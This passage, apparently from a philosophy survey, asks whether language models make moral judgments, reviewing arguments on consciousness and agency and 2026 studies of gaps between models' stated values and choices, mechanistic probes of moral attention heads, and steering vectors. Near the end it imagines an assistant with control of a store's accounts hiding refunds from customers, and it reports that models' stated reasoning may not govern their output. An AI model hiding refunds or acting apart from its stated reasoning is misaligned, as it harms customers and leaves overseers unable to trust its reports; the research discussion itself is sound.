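Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that the main capacities a moral agent needs don't have to involve feeling. For example, her friend Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on that belief when she packs her passport, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. To respond to moral reasons, an agent has to notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an action, and be disposed to decide differently if the reasons change. Feelings help people do these things, but if we learned that someone made moral decisions well without them, we wouldn't conclude that she was insensitive to reasons.

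Semler also discusses an argument by Raffaele Rodogno, who uses an example of a blind woman, much like Michael Smith's, to suggest that fully grasping "wrong" requires moral emotions. Semler thinks this sets the bar too high. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. A defender of Véliz could say that this knowledge is only secondhand. That may be true, but Eleanor's belief about meat is also secondhand, and she still has it. The missing experience seems more important for understanding why pain is bad, or for caring about it, than for believing that pain is bad.

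Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that machines can't act for the right reasons, since that takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat something as a reason. This argument assumes that machines have no such attitudes, so it can't be used to show that they have none. To show why reasons matter, they imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war to kill its members. Even if he shoots only the people a decent soldier would shoot, his reasons make his conduct objectionable. They also argue that nobody can program moral judgment because morality doesn't reduce to rules. Semler answers that this is a problem about programming, not consciousness, and it has less force against language models, because developers don't write the models' verdicts as rules.

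The chatbot in this example may have called the customer's act wrong because of the cashier's loss, or because human raters preferred replies like that. Both could be true. A child may apologize because her parents taught her to and also because she hurt someone. Her upbringing explains how she came to respond to other people's pain, but she can still be responding to it when she apologizes. We could test whether the chatbot is responding to the cashier's loss by changing the story so that the cashier loses nothing and checking whether its answer changes.

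Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a conclusion similar to Semler's from political philosophy. John Rawls counted someone as a person if they had the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, though they think current systems have neither. They add that both capacities have to persist over time, and that a running copy of a model may last only minutes. A few minutes are enough for a moral judgment if it is the event of reaching a conclusion. If it is a lasting belief, we have to look at what carries over between conversations, such as the trained model's disposition to give the same verdict tomorrow.

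Consciousness would matter more for some kinds of moral judgment than for others. Kriegel thinks guilt can be a moral judgment. If he is right, and guilt has to be felt, then a system that felt nothing could make moral judgments only as beliefs.

### An ethics of its own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what an AI system would need in order to have an ethics of its own rather than one imposed by engineers. Lu proposes that the system must be able to work out which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when they turn out to be inconsistent. Lu says that current models can't work out which principles to follow, because they produce moral statements by predicting tokens. Lu also gives models no credit when constraints imposed by engineers keep them from doing harm.

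Lu offers the conditions only as a working threshold, and they are a reasonable starting point, but they don't support such a quick verdict on current models. Lu says that a system's abilities matter and the process behind them doesn't, but then cites the process as grounds for denying that models reason morally. By Lu's own standard, we should give a model conflicting principles and see whether it can work out which to keep.

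Engineers' influence can't settle the matter either. Lu credits AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at Go, with its own insight into the game, although its designers chose its goal. But ethics has nothing like the result of a Go game, which could vindicate a move that surprised the experts. If a model concluded that people have a duty to keep extra change, we would have no such result to check whether it was right.

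Lu's conditions also require more than is needed to make a moral judgment. Leo hasn't worked out his own principles, and the amoralist doesn't intend to do what is right. Lu could accept this, because someone may make moral judgments without having an ethics of her own. In that case, a model that failed Lu's test might still judge that the customer did wrong.

### Stated values and later choices

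A cognitivist would say that a chatbot makes a moral judgment if it believes that a customer did wrong. An expressivist would require a state that opposes the act, not just a tendency to use the word "wrong." An internalist would also require a link to action. If a chatbot can control a store's accounts and says that hiding a refund from a customer is wrong, it should have some tendency not to hide one, at least when nothing interferes. An externalist could accept an artificial amoralist, a system that makes moral judgments without being motivated to act on them.

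Several studies compare the values that models endorse with what they choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models and a group of people a standard 40-item values questionnaire, then scenarios in which they had to choose what to do. The average correlation between declared values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both correlations are weak, as declared values account for about 10 percent of the variation in the models' choices and 17 percent in the people's.

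The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret. Each correlation is calculated from only ten values, so its standard error for a single model is about 0.3. People make moral judgments despite a gap of nearly the same size, so the gap can't show that models don't. The questionnaire also covers values such as achievement and pleasure, which needn't be moral.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote, and found consistent mismatches even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatches more than intervening in the reasoning did, which suggests that the stated reasoning has limited control over the dialogue. But dialogue need not reflect its writer's values. A novelist who thinks lying is wrong can write a convincing liar, and a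 model that has learned how people talk may likewise write lines that fall short of its stated values.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, that also found a substantial gap. In a third study it reviews, by Rozen and colleagues, the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them. A small change of method could therefore affect whether the same model appears to act on the values it states. *Mind the Gap* (2026) is devoted to this problem.

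### Looking inside

Other researchers intervene in a model's internal activity. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*, and researchers can add a multiple of another list, *v*, which they associate with some moral concern:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the activity toward *v*, and a negative α pushes it away. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses this method to test whether such directions affect behavior. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2 7B, removing the direction for one moral concern damaged the model's continuations about that concern more than those about other concerns. The paper calls these checks preliminary because they didn't include random directions for comparison.

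Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran a more careful test in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong," the parts responsible might respond to moral content, to any evaluation of conduct, or just to the word "morally." To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of phrases, one better and one worse, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs were moral, some involved other norms, such as prudence or etiquette, and some only described how good a thing or situation was. After five annotators checked the pairs, 227 remained.

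The researchers studied 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they had already identified ten attention heads (parts that carry information forward from earlier words) that changed its moral answers. They copied the output of these heads from one prompt in a pair into the other and measured how far the answer moved. If the heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

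These heads affect the models' verdicts. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them erased 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 percent when ten random heads were removed. So the models seem to use largely the same parts to evaluate theft, rudeness and recklessness.

The models can also tell these apart. When asked which of five categories a pair belonged to, every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 percent of prompts. But this information had little influence on the models' verdicts. When the researchers removed the direction that carried it, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models they tested this way.

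A shared mechanism doesn't rule out moral judgments by the models, since people may also use a general capacity for evaluation when they judge right and wrong. A bigger limitation is that in most of the tests the models completed a phrase, and even the models trained as assistants received it as plain text. A model could use these heads to predict what people would write, which is close to using "wrong" in inverted commas.

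*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a model allocates resources, which is closer to conduct. It builds a steering direction from 655 internal features that differed between generous and selfish conditions, then measures how applying that direction under a neutral prompt changes the model's allocations. It also applies the direction to choices about risk and delay, which can help show whether the direction is specific to generosity.

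How much such findings count for depends on the theory of moral judgment:

| Finding | Cognitivist | Expressivist | Internalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared values predict choices poorly | Weak evidence against belief, since people often fail to act on beliefs | Stronger evidence against disapproval, which should affect choices | Strong evidence only if the model shows no tendency at all to act on the value |
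| The same heads drive moral and other verdicts | Compatible with moral belief if other parts supply the moral content | What we might expect if moral disapproval is a form of general disapproval | Little evidence until we know whether the heads affect conduct |
| Information about the moral category slightly affects the verdict | Some evidence that the model uses moral content | Little evidence, since the information could affect only the choice of words | Little evidence, for the same reason |
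| Steering changes how generously a model allocates | Little evidence without a link to what the model represents as right | Some evidence of a practical state, though not yet a moral one | Some evidence of a link to action if the same features also affect verdicts |

An experiment that combined the last two approaches would tell us more. Researchers could find the parts of an assistant model that make it call hiding a refund wrong, weaken them, and then give the model control of a store's accounts. If its verdicts changed but it handled refunds as before, those parts would probably affect only what it calls the act. If it also began hiding refunds, while its other work stayed the same, an expressivist or an internalist would have some of the evidence they need. A cognitivist would still want to know whether the model's inferences also changed, for example about whether the store owed its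 customers compensation.
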